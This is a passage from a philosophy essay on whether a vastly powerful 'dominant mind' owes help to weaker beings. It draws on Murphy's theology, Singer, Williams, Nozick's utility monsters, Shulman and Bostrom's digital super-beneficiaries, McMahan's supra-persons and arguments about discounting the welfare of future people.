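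Murphy then goes through four explanations of why one person's good gives other people reasons. Followers of Hobbes appeal to *mutual need*, but God is neither vulnerable nor dependent. Followers of Hume appeal to *natural sympathy*, but Murphy thinks that a perfect being has no psychological dispositions beyond those that come with being rational.

Followers of Aristotle appeal to *the norms of our kind*. A good human being is concerned for others, much as a good wolf hunts with its pack. God isn't a human being, so falling short of human excellence would not be a defect in God.

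The last explanation is Kantian, and Murphy takes its wording from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On this view, each of us is only "one person among others", and the others are equally real. If I think my own pain matters, it is arbitrary to deny that yours does. Murphy replies that God isn't merely one person among others. He sets aside versions of Kant's view in which it is simply asserted that moral norms bind every rational being, because that is the point in dispute.

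The first three replies are fairly convincing, but the fourth is harder to accept. Ebels-Duggan (2019), in another review of *God's Own Ethics*, argues that in the best version of the Kantian argument, we have to value ourselves simply as beings that choose and act. God chooses and acts too, so it isn't clear why the other differences between God and us would matter, however large.

However, Ebels-Duggan also doubts that the argument gives anyone as strong a duty to help as Murphy supposes. Kantians typically think that we must respect other people and have a *wide* duty to promote their happiness, which leaves us a lot of freedom about when and how to do so. If that is right, God's ethics may be much like ours because ours is less demanding than we thought. This is plausible when helping means giving up a weekend, but less so when it means pressing Duncan's button.

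Murphy considers a fifth possibility his opponents' best hope: that rational creatures are valuable in themselves, and that this gives every possible rational agent a reason to help them. He replies that this claim about reasons is controversial, and especially implausible if God is the source of whatever value creatures have.

### The argument from sovereignty

If Murphy is right so far, we have no good argument that God must help us. He also has an argument that God need not, which Wilson, in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, sets out like this:

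1. A perfect being has every pure perfection to the greatest possible degree.
2. Sovereignty is a pure perfection.
3. A being would not have complete sovereignty if it necessarily had requiring reasons to create anything or to promote creatures' well-being.
4. So a perfect being does not necessarily have such reasons.

A *pure* perfection is one that doesn't presuppose any limitation. Knowledge is a pure perfection, but courage isn't, because only a being that could be hurt can be courageous. Murphy's notion of "sovereignty" includes discretion as well as power, where discretion is the freedom to choose how the world will be. A being that had to catch every falling beam might have unlimited power over beams but little discretion in how to use it.

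Murphy argues that we have some reason to think a being could have this much discretion, even though suffering may seem to demand a response from anyone who can give one. When we can't otherwise tell how great a perfection could be, Murphy holds, we have some reason to believe that the greater version is possible. For example, philosophers disagree about whether there are truths about what people would freely have done in situations that never arose. Murphy thinks we have some reason to believe these truths exist, because God would be greater for knowing them.

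But people disagree about what would make God greater. Swinburne thinks a perfect being surely wouldn't allow its creatures to suffer for no good reason. Murphy says this doesn't seem true to him, and wouldn't have seemed true to Thomas Aquinas or Duns Scotus either. Aristotle even thought it absurd that God would think about limited beings like us. If we start with Swinburne's idea of greatness, the same rule of method could lead us to a God who catches the beam.

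Murphy also has to explain how it could be rational to ignore a chance to make the world better. He answers that God already contains all intrinsic value, and that everything else is good only by participating in God's goodness. Creating people and making them happy therefore brings about more good things but not more goodness, as Climenhaga (2020) explains in a third review of *God's Own Ethics*. In the same way, printing more copies of a poem doesn't produce more poetry.

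But something can get its goodness from elsewhere and still be good in itself, just as a candle lit from another candle has its own flame. *Intrinsically Good, God Created Them* (2025) challenges the assumption that derived goodness cannot be intrinsic. In *Intrinsic value and love*, Wielenberg (2017) argues against Murphy from both the intrinsic value of human beings and the intrinsic badness of their suffering.

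Murphy holds that suffering is bad because of what it does to those who suffer, not intrinsically, so we have reason to care about it only insofar as we have reason to care about them. This reasonably explains why we would want to spare Maria pain, since we would do it for her sake. But he adds that God may fail to care about any particular creature without making a mistake.

### What it would never do, and what it could promise

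Murphy keeps one limit, which is that a perfect being never *intends* evil, either as an end or as a means. If it broke Maria's fingers to teach her patience, its plan would succeed only if her fingers broke. Murphy thinks it would be unfitting for a perfect being's success to depend on an evil. If it merely lets the beam fall, her injury is not part of what it is trying to do.

A supreme mind may still make use of evils that it doesn't intend. Murphy gives the example of wanting another cup of coffee late in the day. He knows it will keep him awake, so he plans to use the night for administrative work, but he doesn't drink the coffee in order to stay awake. Murphy thinks God made use of the early deaths of animals in the evolution of rational creatures without intending those deaths. Duncan finds the distinction between using and intending too tenuous for this purpose.

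Wilson discusses an example of Wielenberg's that shows how little the limit excludes. A being wants a beautiful visual display followed by a symphony, and to get these it creates a few people who live short, agonising lives. The being seems to allow their agony without intending it. Murphy accepts that a perfect being might be able to do this, but says that the sufferers would owe it no allegiance.

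Duncan also doubts that Murphy can keep this limit and reject a duty to help. Murphy often describes the difference as one between *respecting* good and *promoting* it. Duncan asks why a duty to respect a creature's good can restrict God's choices if a duty to promote it can't. Murphy replies that the limit comes from God's own goodness, not the creature's. On this view, God refrains from intending Maria's injury because intending it would be unworthy of God, so Maria does not restrict God's sovereignty.

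This answers the objection as stated, but Duncan has another version of it. If holiness rules out intending evil, it is hard to believe that it permits indifference to evil. Murphy can correctly reply that intending something is a closer relation to it than allowing it. Even so, someone asked to describe how a holy being would act would probably say that it would catch the beam. Basing the limit on God's goodness alone also has a drawback, because God then spares Maria's fingers without owing it to her.

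A perfect being could take on further duties by making promises. Murphy thinks its perfection already makes it worthy of worship, but that we would owe it allegiance only if it committed itself to us in some way. It might promise anyone who freely submits to its will a better life overall, including any afterlife, than they would otherwise have had.

Jordan, in *The Divine Ethic and the Argument from Evil*, replies that this promise might not be worth much. He would prefer a robber who demands "your money, or your life" to one who demands "your money and your phone, or your life", but he would much rather not be robbed. Similarly, a life of much pain and a little happiness is better than one of much pain and no happiness, but it may still not be worth living. Murphy thinks it would be reasonable to submit even then, just as people in a natural disaster may have to accept an authority that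 can only make a bad situation less bad. But he agrees that a being that offered so little would not be a loving one.

### A gate that nobody opens

Jordan thinks that Murphy has overlooked rationality. Suppose Jones sees on a surveillance camera that a high fence has trapped a deer in the path of a forest fire. She can open a gate by flipping a switch, without harming or inconveniencing anyone, but she has no moral duty to do so. If she leaves the gate closed for no reason, Jordan thinks we would still conclude that she lacks something important, namely mercy.

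His argument about God has two main premises. The first is that a perfectly rational being that could bring about either of two outcomes will not choose the one it judges worse. This conflicts with Robert Adams's view that a perfect God may create less than the best. The second is that a world without pointless suffering is better than an otherwise similar world with it. Together, the premises imply that God would prevent pointless suffering even without a moral duty to do so.

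Murphy objects to the second premise. The fire is plainly worse for the deer, but Jordan's argument requires it to be worse in a sense that every rational being must take into account. The available explanations for why every rational being must do so are the same four as before, and Murphy has argued that none of them applies to God.

Murphy is right that Jordan hasn't explained this. But some of our beliefs about reasons may not need that kind of explanation, and many people are surer that the deer's agony is worth preventing than they are of anything in Hobbes or Aristotle. Murphy also warns us not to trust our intuitions about agents so far outside ordinary life. That is a good reason to be cautious about what God would do, but our belief that the agony is worth preventing comes from knowing what it is like to be burnt.

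Wilson grants Murphy almost everything but makes a different objection. If God has only justifying reasons to help, then God would not be irrational to let the beam fall, but it doesn't follow that God might do it.

To show this, Wilson distinguishes two kinds of justifying reason. If you are alone in your office, nothing counts against waving your arms in the air, but nothing is good about it either, so your reason is *merely permissive*. A *positive* reason means there is something good about the act. Murphy thinks a fully rational being intends only what it judges to be good in some way, so God's reasons to help must be positive. He also thinks God is perfectly free, which means that all God's desires come from recognising reasons.

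In the eels example, you can stay in the kitchen without being irrational because you just feel like it. A being with no whims would have nothing to keep it there. Likewise, if God has some reason to catch the beam and none to let it fall, God has most motive to catch it, and no whim could interfere.

This may sound like a requirement under another name. Wilson answers that a being with whims could let the beam fall and still be perfectly rational, so perfect freedom, not rationality, rules this out for God. Murphy could say instead that God just chooses, like the hungry donkey in the old puzzle that must pick one of two equal bales of hay. But the donkey's hunger gives it a motive to eat one of the bales. If God's reasons provide no motive and God has no other desires, it is hard to see why God would choose anything.

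God might still let the beam fall for other positive reasons, perhaps to do with beauty or holiness. But then we would again have to look for God's reasons for allowing suffering, which Murphy hoped to make unnecessary.

### What a merely powerful mind can borrow

The dominant mind is far stronger than the villagers, but it didn't create them, their value doesn't come from it, and it may have many faults. Only some of Murphy's premises are true of it.

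| Murphy's premise | What makes it true of a mind | Is it true of the dominant mind? |
|---|---|---|
| It has no need of others and nothing to fear from them | Great power | Yes |
| It has no natural sympathy | Its psychology | Perhaps |
| The norms of human beings don't apply to it | Not being human | Perhaps |
| It isn't one person among others | Being the source of everything else, or something close to it | No |
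| Others have no value of their own to set against its choices | Being the source of all value | No |
| Duties to help would take away from its sovereignty, which must be complete | Absolute perfection | No |
| It never intends evil | Absolute perfection | Not necessarily |

Great power by itself removes only the reasons that come from mutual need. Sympathy depends on what the mind is like, and a very powerful mind may be very fond of the villagers. If the mind is a human being who has become powerful, the norms of our kind still apply to it. If it isn't human, its own kind may have norms of concern for others, but we can't infer those norms from its power.

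Nagel's argument still applies to the dominant mind, because it depends on other people being equally real, not equally strong. Greater power certainly affects what the mind can do, but the man in front of Duncan's button has complete power over malaria, and nobody would think this made the patients less real or gave him less reason to press it. His case is a problem for anyone who defends the mind by borrowing Murphy's claim that different agents have different reasons and arguing that a large difference in power must count for something.

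The argument from sovereignty doesn't apply to the dominant mind. That mind would have more discretion if it didn't have to help others, but this is no evidence that it doesn't have to. Murphy can infer what is true of God from what would make God greater only because he defines God as perfect, and nobody has defined the dominant mind that way.

Wilson's point reassures us less about a finite mind than about God. The dominant mind probably has whims, so it may let the beam fall even if it has most reason to catch it. It could promise Maria that it would catch every beam from now on, but she would have to trust it to keep its word. And if it decided that, like Murphy's God, it had no duty to help her, that decision wouldn't give it the holiness that stops Murphy's God from breaking her fingers.

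## Does greater power enlarge a mind's duties, or its claims?

A villager who is too weak to lift a fallen roof beam off someone's leg does nothing wrong by leaving it there. The dominant mind could lift it, so its power seems to give it duties that the villagers don't have. But many people think that greater beings matter more. We spend far more on a sick child than on a sick frog, and a mind as far above us as we are above frogs might expect similar priority over us.

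### From being able to help to having to help

The best-known argument that ability brings duty comes from Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, or about £50 each, and all donors together had given about £65 million. His argument runs roughly as follows:

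1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent a great deal of this suffering without such a sacrifice.
4. So they ought to prevent it.

To support the second step, Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. He also offers a weaker version of this step, which says we ought to prevent *very* bad things if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The stronger version could require human beings to keep giving until they suffered as much as the people they were helping. A dominant mind loses nothing by lifting a beam, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters to it.

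Singer's principle is the same for everyone, and greater power only makes it apply more often. The villager ought to lift the beam too, if she can.

Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), ties responsibility more closely to particular people. According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, he holds that we have special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to our choices or dependent on them. This principle is meant to explain the duties of parents and friends, but it also covers people to whom we have promised nothing. Everyone in the valley depends on the dominant mind for almost everything, so it stands to all of them somewhat as a parent stands to a small child. If ten strong swimmers were standing by the pond, the child would depend less on any one of them, and under Goodin's principle each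 might have a weaker duty to help. Singer thinks the presence of other swimmers doesn't weaken anyone's duty if those swimmers do nothing.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology changes what ethics has to cover. Older moral theories could concentrate on how people treat those around them, because human actions rarely had effects much further away. He argued that as our actions reach further, we become responsible for more, and we also acquire a duty to learn what our actions will do.

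Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, explains that Jonas reversed an older picture of responsibility, in which subjects had to justify themselves to God or the sovereign. Jonas thought the powerful must justify themselves to the vulnerable. On his view, Job had a better right to question God than God had to question Job in reply.

None of these arguments derives duties from power alone. A mind that could rearrange every crystal in a lifeless canyon would have little reason to do so. Its power over the villagers gives it duties only if their interests already give it reasons to act, and Mark Murphy denied that creatures' interests give God such reasons.

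### Four excuses

People who fail to help usually say that they would have had to give up too much, that they didn't know, that someone else could have done it, or that they have their own lives to lead.

*Cost* is a good excuse for most of us, because anyone who tried to help everybody would soon be poor and exhausted. A single rescue may be no burden to the dominant mind, but rescues add up. Suppose there are a billion emergencies a day. If each takes a millionth of a second of the mind's undivided attention, it will finish in about 17 minutes. If each takes a thousandth of a second, a day's emergencies will take more than eleven days, and the mind will have to choose whom to help. Lack of time would then excuse even a far more powerful mind for missing some emergencies, but not for ignoring them all.

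Ignorance excuses a villager who never heard about the flood in the next valley. A dominant mind probably saw the flood coming, and if it didn't, Jonas would ask why it hadn't looked. But it may still not know all the distant effects of its actions, and there are more of these effects to miss because its actions reach further.

As for *other helpers*, Singer discusses someone who argues that he needs to give only £5, because the refugees would have enough if everybody gave that much. Singer replies that this follows only if everybody else will actually give £5. The dominant mind cannot argue this way about a flood that nobody else can stop. It can do so about small troubles, such as broken fences that villagers can mend themselves, and Singer accepts that we may owe less when we know that others are already helping.

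Some philosophers have also excused human beings in general from demanding duties. J. O. Urmson suggested that duties prohibit behaviour that would make it intolerable to live together. He and Henry Sidgwick thought that a basic moral code should not go too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, or they will stop following it. Singer answers that Urmson's suggestion may explain why we distinguish duty from charity but doesn't justify the distinction, and that what people can manage depends partly on what others expect of them. But a dominant mind isn't an ordinary person, and excusing it would not help anybody else to keep the rules. Someone who thinks Singer asks too much of humans can therefore still think he is right about a dominant mind.

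### A life of one's own

The fourth excuse is harder to dismiss. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, it will hire someone more enthusiastic about the work, so a utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitment as one more preference to add to the total. If George has to abandon it whenever doing so would increase the total, he loses his *integrity*, because his actions no longer express what he cares about.

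Greater power removes many conflicts between a mind's own projects and helping others. A human composer who answered every call for help would never finish a symphony, but the dominant mind may be able to compose and help at the same time. Power does not remove the conflict when the project itself requires not helping. If the mind wants to record the valley's history without interfering, any rescue would spoil the record, however easy the rescue was.

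Williams's argument applies to this mind as well as to George, because it depends on what an agent's life is about, not on how powerful the agent is. But Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives from a firing squad by shooting one of them, and Williams thought Jim probably should. If saving nineteen lives can outweigh Jim's horror of killing, saving a village can surely outweigh a wish for an unspoiled record.

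Williams also denied that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If we were, the dominant mind would be as responsible as the thief for every theft in the valley. It seems more plausible that the mind should have stopped some of the thefts but is less responsible for them than the thief.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), offers a more measured form of this excuse. He thinks that morality should leave room for each agent's personal point of view, so agents may give their own interests extra weight. We can write the permission as a simple formula. If helping would cost the agent *c* and spare others a harm of *h*, and the agent may count its own losses *M* times as heavily as other people's, it may decline to help when

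h ≤ M × c

If M is 50, for example, and driving a stranger to hospital would lower Anna's welfare by 2 units, she may refuse as long as the stranger would lose no more than 100. If lifting a beam would lower the dominant mind's welfare by 0.001 units, it may let someone suffer a harm of up to 0.05 units, which might be a stubbed toe but not a crushed hand. If helping wouldn't lower its welfare, the permission doesn't cover any harm.

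However, Scheffler's permission depends on how much the agent loses, and a powerful agent could still lose a great deal. If interrupting its symphony caused the mind 100 units of agony, the formula would let it ignore harms of up to 5,000 units. So power usually shrinks the permission, but a great capacity for suffering would enlarge it again.

### Do the drowned have a complaint?

Suppose the mind lets a flood drown the village for no reason. Singer would say that it acted wrongly, but a utilitarian need not add that it wronged the villagers. Singer also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has "in superabundance is owed, of natural right, to the poor". If Aquinas was right, a rich man who keeps his surplus bread is keeping it from the people it belongs to. Almost everything the dominant mind has is surplus, and its help might also count as surplus that it owes the villagers.

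Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that such a right could depend on how easy it is to help. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), she imagines being so ill that only the touch of Henry Fonda's cool hand will save her. She has no right to have him fly across the country to provide it. If he were across the room, it would be indecent of him to refuse, but she thinks she would still have no right to his touch. She found it a shocking idea that people's rights should disappear as they get harder to respect. By the same reasoning, the mind should have stopped the flood, but the villagers had no right to its help.

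One reply is that some rights have conditions. A patient may have a right to treatment at any hospital with a free bed. If every bed is full, her right hasn't faded, because it never covered a bed someone else was using. People may likewise always have had a right to be rescued by anyone who can save their lives without giving anything up. We might rarely notice this right because rescuers nearly always have to give something up. This doesn't prove that the right exists, but it removes Thomson's reason for finding it shocking. And if there are any rights to be helped, it is hard to think of a better case for one than a village that only one being could save, with no effort.

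The mind wouldn't necessarily wrong everyone who came to harm. If two beams fell and it could catch only one, the person under the other would have a complaint only if the mind had chosen unfairly. It also wouldn't wrong a climber by letting her take a risk she wanted to take, or a chess player by letting him lose. Preventing those harms would also prevent the climb and the game, and Singer's principle doesn't require us to prevent a harm if we would have to sacrifice something comparably important. Some people would refuse the mind's help altogether, and helping them against their will might be a form of domination.

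### Grain for the monster

If the mind matters more than the villagers, though, perhaps they should make sacrifices for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, beings that gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He thought utilitarianism would require us to sacrifice everyone to them.

Suppose ten villagers have ten sacks of grain. One sack keeps one villager alive for a year, which is worth 5 units of welfare to her. A monster enjoys grain so much that it gains 20 units from every sack, and it never gets full.

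| Sacks for the villagers | Sacks for the monster | Villagers' welfare | Monster's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The total is highest when the monster gets everything and the villagers starve. Utilitarians can usually recommend sharing, because a second sack does a person less good than the first. That argument fails here because the monster's tenth sack is worth as much to it as its first.

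Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. That is a good reason to distrust our reaction to Nozick's monster. But the monster in the table raises the same problem, even though it gets only four times as much from a sack as a villager does.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that artificial minds could be *super-beneficiaries*, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also have more intense pleasures than we do. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them much. Engineers would be under no such pressure.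 If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could also make a mind whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as one that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the paper seems to conflate one being that outweighs us with many beings that do so together. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first route to one that they list is rapid copying, which produces a crowd. A million hungry minds would have a large claim on the grain for the same reason that a million hungry people would, but copying doesn't show that one dominant mind would have such a claim.

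People who reject utilitarianism may still have to favour the monster in some cases. They can say that nobody may take the villagers' grain, since the villagers would get nothing in return for starving. But if a government distributes public grain according to need or benefit, a super-beneficiary may have the best claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, but only because they expect digital minds to make the world astronomically rich. The same split of the village's grain would leave the villagers with a thousandth of a sack.

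The table does not include power. A mind that controlled the rivers and the weather might feel nothing, or might enjoy one cup of tea a day and want no more. The monster could be helpless. Power may even weaken a mind's claim to other people's grain, because a dominant mind can probably grow its own.

In bargaining, a stronger party can hold out for a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom discuss weighting each party's preferences by the outcome of such a bargain, but warn that this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right. John Rawls had already rejected the idea that an advantage in making threats can decide what is just.

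### Hurting more and counting for more

A being could also have a stronger claim because each unit of its welfare counts for more. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a *super-patient* and cite Shelly Kagan, who argues that we should weight interests by the moral status of whoever has them.

To see the difference, suppose Maria and the mind each have a headache and there is only one pill. If Maria's headache hurts 5 units and the mind's hurts 20, giving the pill to the mind relieves more suffering. Maria would get it if the numbers were reversed, so this is no insult to her. Now suppose the mind is a super-patient whose welfare counts four times as much as hers. It would get the pill even if its headache hurt only 2 units and hers hurt 5, because 4 × 2 is more than 5.

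Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that we should not expect anything to have a higher moral status than persons. He thinks that anyone who passes a certain threshold, such as being able to give and respond to reasons, is a person, and that all persons have equal status. People already differ a good deal in how well they reason. Someone who became enormously better at reasoning would presumably be an enhanced person rather than a higher kind of being.

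McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, is less sure. He imagines *supra-persons*, whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Most of us think it can be permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save enough others from being wrongfully killed. Suppose we would have to save about a thousand. McMahan finds it plausible that we could kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons, and that we might have to save 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person.

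McMahan also assumes that supra-persons have a much greater capacity for well-being and live much longer than we do, so our reaction to these numbers may reflect how much supra-persons would lose rather than a higher status. A fairer test would be a being that was far cleverer than we are but no happier and no longer-lived. Few people would insist that killing it must save 2,000 lives to be justified, just as few would require more lives to be saved to justify killing a mathematician than to justify killing her brother.

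McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present capacities would not raise a being's moral status. But new capacities might emerge, as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler abilities in animals. Many people have thought that free will gives us a higher status than animals. If we turned out to lack it in the full sense and supra-persons had it, their status might be higher than ours. They might also experience other beings' mental states directly while reflecting on them, which could make them better moral agents than we are.

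The first suggestion is unconvincing, because people who stop believing in free will rarely conclude that killing them would now be less serious. The second shows that we might have good reason to admire supra-persons, but not that their interests count for more. We admire a saint more than a thief without thinking that her toothache matters more than his.

McMahan says that these speculations prove nothing, but he thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if there were exactly one threshold, with us above it and every animal below it. This is a fair warning about our own bias, and it also applies to a supra-person who concludes that there is a second threshold and that it is just above it.

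Other philosophers disagree about whether enhanced beings would have a higher moral status than ours, and about what would follow if they did. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) thinks Buchanan has not ruled out higher-status beings, and that their arrival might make it permissible to harm us in ways that are now wrong. Even so, he argues, the overall distribution of immunity to harm need not be worse.

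Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways a being might have higher moral standing than we do. One is to have much more of what already gives us standing, such as rationality or the capacity for joy. He notes that we don't normally give extra consideration to people who feel more joy and sorrow than others, so perhaps standing stops increasing once a being has enough of these capacities. Another is to have some valuable property that we can't even conceive of, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who believe standing has several sources can't rule this out. But the mere possibility gives the villagers no reason to defer to the dominant mind, and they couldn't check if it claimed to have such a property.

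The third way involves beings that are hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and merge again. Suppose the village shares its ten sacks equally, and the monster splits just before the distribution. With 110 recipients, each villager gets an eleventh of a sack and the monster gets about nine sacks in total. Here, the ability to split really would enlarge the monster's claim, but this seems to be a good reason to change the rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where a person who made copies of herself might have to share her one vote with them.

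We can have ordinary reasons to give powerful beings priority in an emergency. If the dominant mind runs the hospital and every patient will die without it, we should repair it first. We would treat an injured surgeon first for the same reason, without thinking she matters more than her patients.

Suppose Maria wakes up one morning with complete control of the weather but is otherwise unchanged. Her headache is no worse than it was the night before, and her new power would be an odd reason to give her the last pill. But she now has a duty to end the drought in the next valley, which she could do nothing about the day before.

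## How should such a mind weigh distant and future beings?

The drought in the next valley is a day's walk from Maria's house. A dominant mind could also help people on the other side of the planet, and people who will not be born for centuries. Most of us do much less for such people than for our neighbours, for several reasons.

Suppose the mind has time for only one job tonight. It can cure a villager of a fever that would otherwise kill him, or it can mend a crack in a dam that would otherwise burst in 500 years and drown two people. Someone who thinks it should cure the fever might say that mending the dam may do no good, because the village could be empty by then. Or they might say that people in 500 years will be richer and better able to look after themselves. The repair could also have effects that nobody can foresee, such as encouraging more people to build below the dam. The mind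 may have a special tie to the villager, whom it has known since he was a boy. Finally, they might say that the two deaths count for less just because they are 500 years away.

Only this last reason is *pure time preference*, which gives a benefit less weight just because it comes later. The other reasons depend on things that usually, but not always, accompany distance in time. If the mind knows that the dam will burst and that nobody else will mend it, it can't appeal to uncertainty. It also can't appeal to the victims' wealth if that wealth won't save them from drowning.

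Economists put two of these reasons into one formula, which Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, traces to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly return that an investment must earn to be worth a sacrifice today, g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the rate of pure time preference. If g is 2 per cent, η is 1 and δ is 1 per cent, the investment must return 3 per cent a year. In a well-known dispute about climate change, the economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 per cent. Stern thought pure time preference was indefensible, and his 0.1 per cent was instead a discount for uncertainty, an estimate of the yearly risk that humanity dies out.

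### One life now or 145 later

Pure time preference compounds like interest. At a constant rate δ, one life now counts for as much as (1 + δ)ᵗ lives in t years. At 1 per cent a year for 500 years, that is

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

So the mind should cure the villager even if the dam would drown 144 people.

| Yearly rate | Lives in 100 years that equal one now | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
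| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | About 21,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 | About 2.9 million |

Henry Sidgwick thought that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed only that we are less certain of our effects on later people. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination" (quoted in Lloyd 2021, *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*).

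Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that if I leave broken glass in a wood and a child cuts herself on it, it doesn't seem to matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. He also compared time with space. We usually know less about faraway people and have weaker ties to them, but nobody thinks a death becomes 1 per cent less important with every mile.

Lloyd disagrees with all three. In his main example, someone trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should disarm the first. Lloyd concludes that nearness in time may by itself strengthen a duty to save people.

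People may still have doubts that the example rules out. They may think that in seventy years the second town might move, or someone might break into the bunker. Shane Frederick's 2003 survey, which Lloyd discusses, has the same difficulty. Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year, but Frederick suspected that some people doubted the later benefits would arrive.

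In the same survey, 64 per cent of people said that a death from pollution next year and one a century from now were "equally bad". Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad while we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. That is true, since a father can think another child's death just as bad as his own child's and still save his own first. But the reply supports preventing the earlier death first only if nearness in time strengthens our duty to someone, a bit as being their father does.

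If Ramsey was right about the imagination, a mind that could picture the people below the dam as clearly as the man with the fever would have no pure time preference. Lloyd doubts this explanation, because 6,000 strangers in seventy years are no harder to picture than 5,000 strangers today if they live in much the same way. So a better imagination may not settle the matter, and we still have to ask whether nearness in time is the sort of tie that justifies giving people more weight.

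### Ties that fade

Mogensen thinks that a real tie lies behind some of our preference for the near future. The philosopher Simon Caney had argued that a person's date of birth doesn't lower their moral status or make their needs less pressing. Mogensen accepts this but points out that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower status. Similarly, the next generation are our children, the one after that are our grandchildren, and our ties to each generation get weaker. He calls the resulting view *discounting for kinship*, and he still defends it in the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*

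Parfit made two objections to using kinship this way. The first is that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not if the one were their own child.

Parfit's other objection limits the view much more. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. When it fades, the concern we owe to strangers remains, so we should never count a distant descendant for less than a living stranger. Suppose we discount at 1.5 per cent a year for 500 years, so that one of us counts for as much as 1,710 descendants. We would then have to count one of us for as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". At 1 per cent, the number would still be 145.

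Kinship also gives us no reason to prefer strangers who are alive today to strangers who will live later. Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have ties that none of its members has. He imagines that Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are all drowning. The two mothers can save two of them, but only by working together. Hiroko has no reason to prefer saving Nikki to saving Zoya, and Nadezhda has no reason to prefer saving Kasei to saving Zoya. Yet together they seem to have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have more reason to care about the next generation, their children, than about later ones.

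This doesn't remove the limit, as Mogensen admits. From humanity's point of view there are no living strangers, but there would be if we had discovered people on another planet. It would be odd if our duties to people living 500 years from now depended on whether we had made such a discovery.

A dominant mind may have no parents, children or cousins, in which case kinship would give it no reason to count distant or future beings for less. But people are also partial to friends and to those they have made promises to. If the mind has looked after the feverish villager for thirty years, it may owe him something that it doesn't owe to people it has never met. This tie doesn't fade smoothly over the centuries, and it would hold just as well if the villager were in suspended animation and due to wake in 500 years. Mogensen considers whether merely living at the same time is a tie, as fighting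 in the same war is for soldiers, and thinks it must be very weak.

The mind might instead take on other people's ties. If the villagers ask it to act for them, it may put their children first, as a guardian would. That would justify spending the villagers' own savings on their children. It is less clear that acting for the villagers would justify letting strangers drown when the mind could save them with its own power.

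A mind that lives for centuries may also abandon its own plans if it gives more weight to people alive at the time it decides. Suppose it counts anyone alive today three times as much as anyone who lives ten or more years later, and it must plan to save either one person in year 10 or two people in year 20. Today it prefers to save the two, because all three people count equally. But when year 10 comes, the one person counts for three and the two still count for one each, so it abandons its plan. Mogensen doesn't think such reversals are irrational for a society, because the people who make the later decision are different people with different loyalties. The dominant mind would be making both decisions itself, so it would have to plot against itself, like Hortense and her thugs. A constant discount rate would avoid the reversal, but people far enough in the future would then count for less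 than strangers.

### Effects that nobody can see

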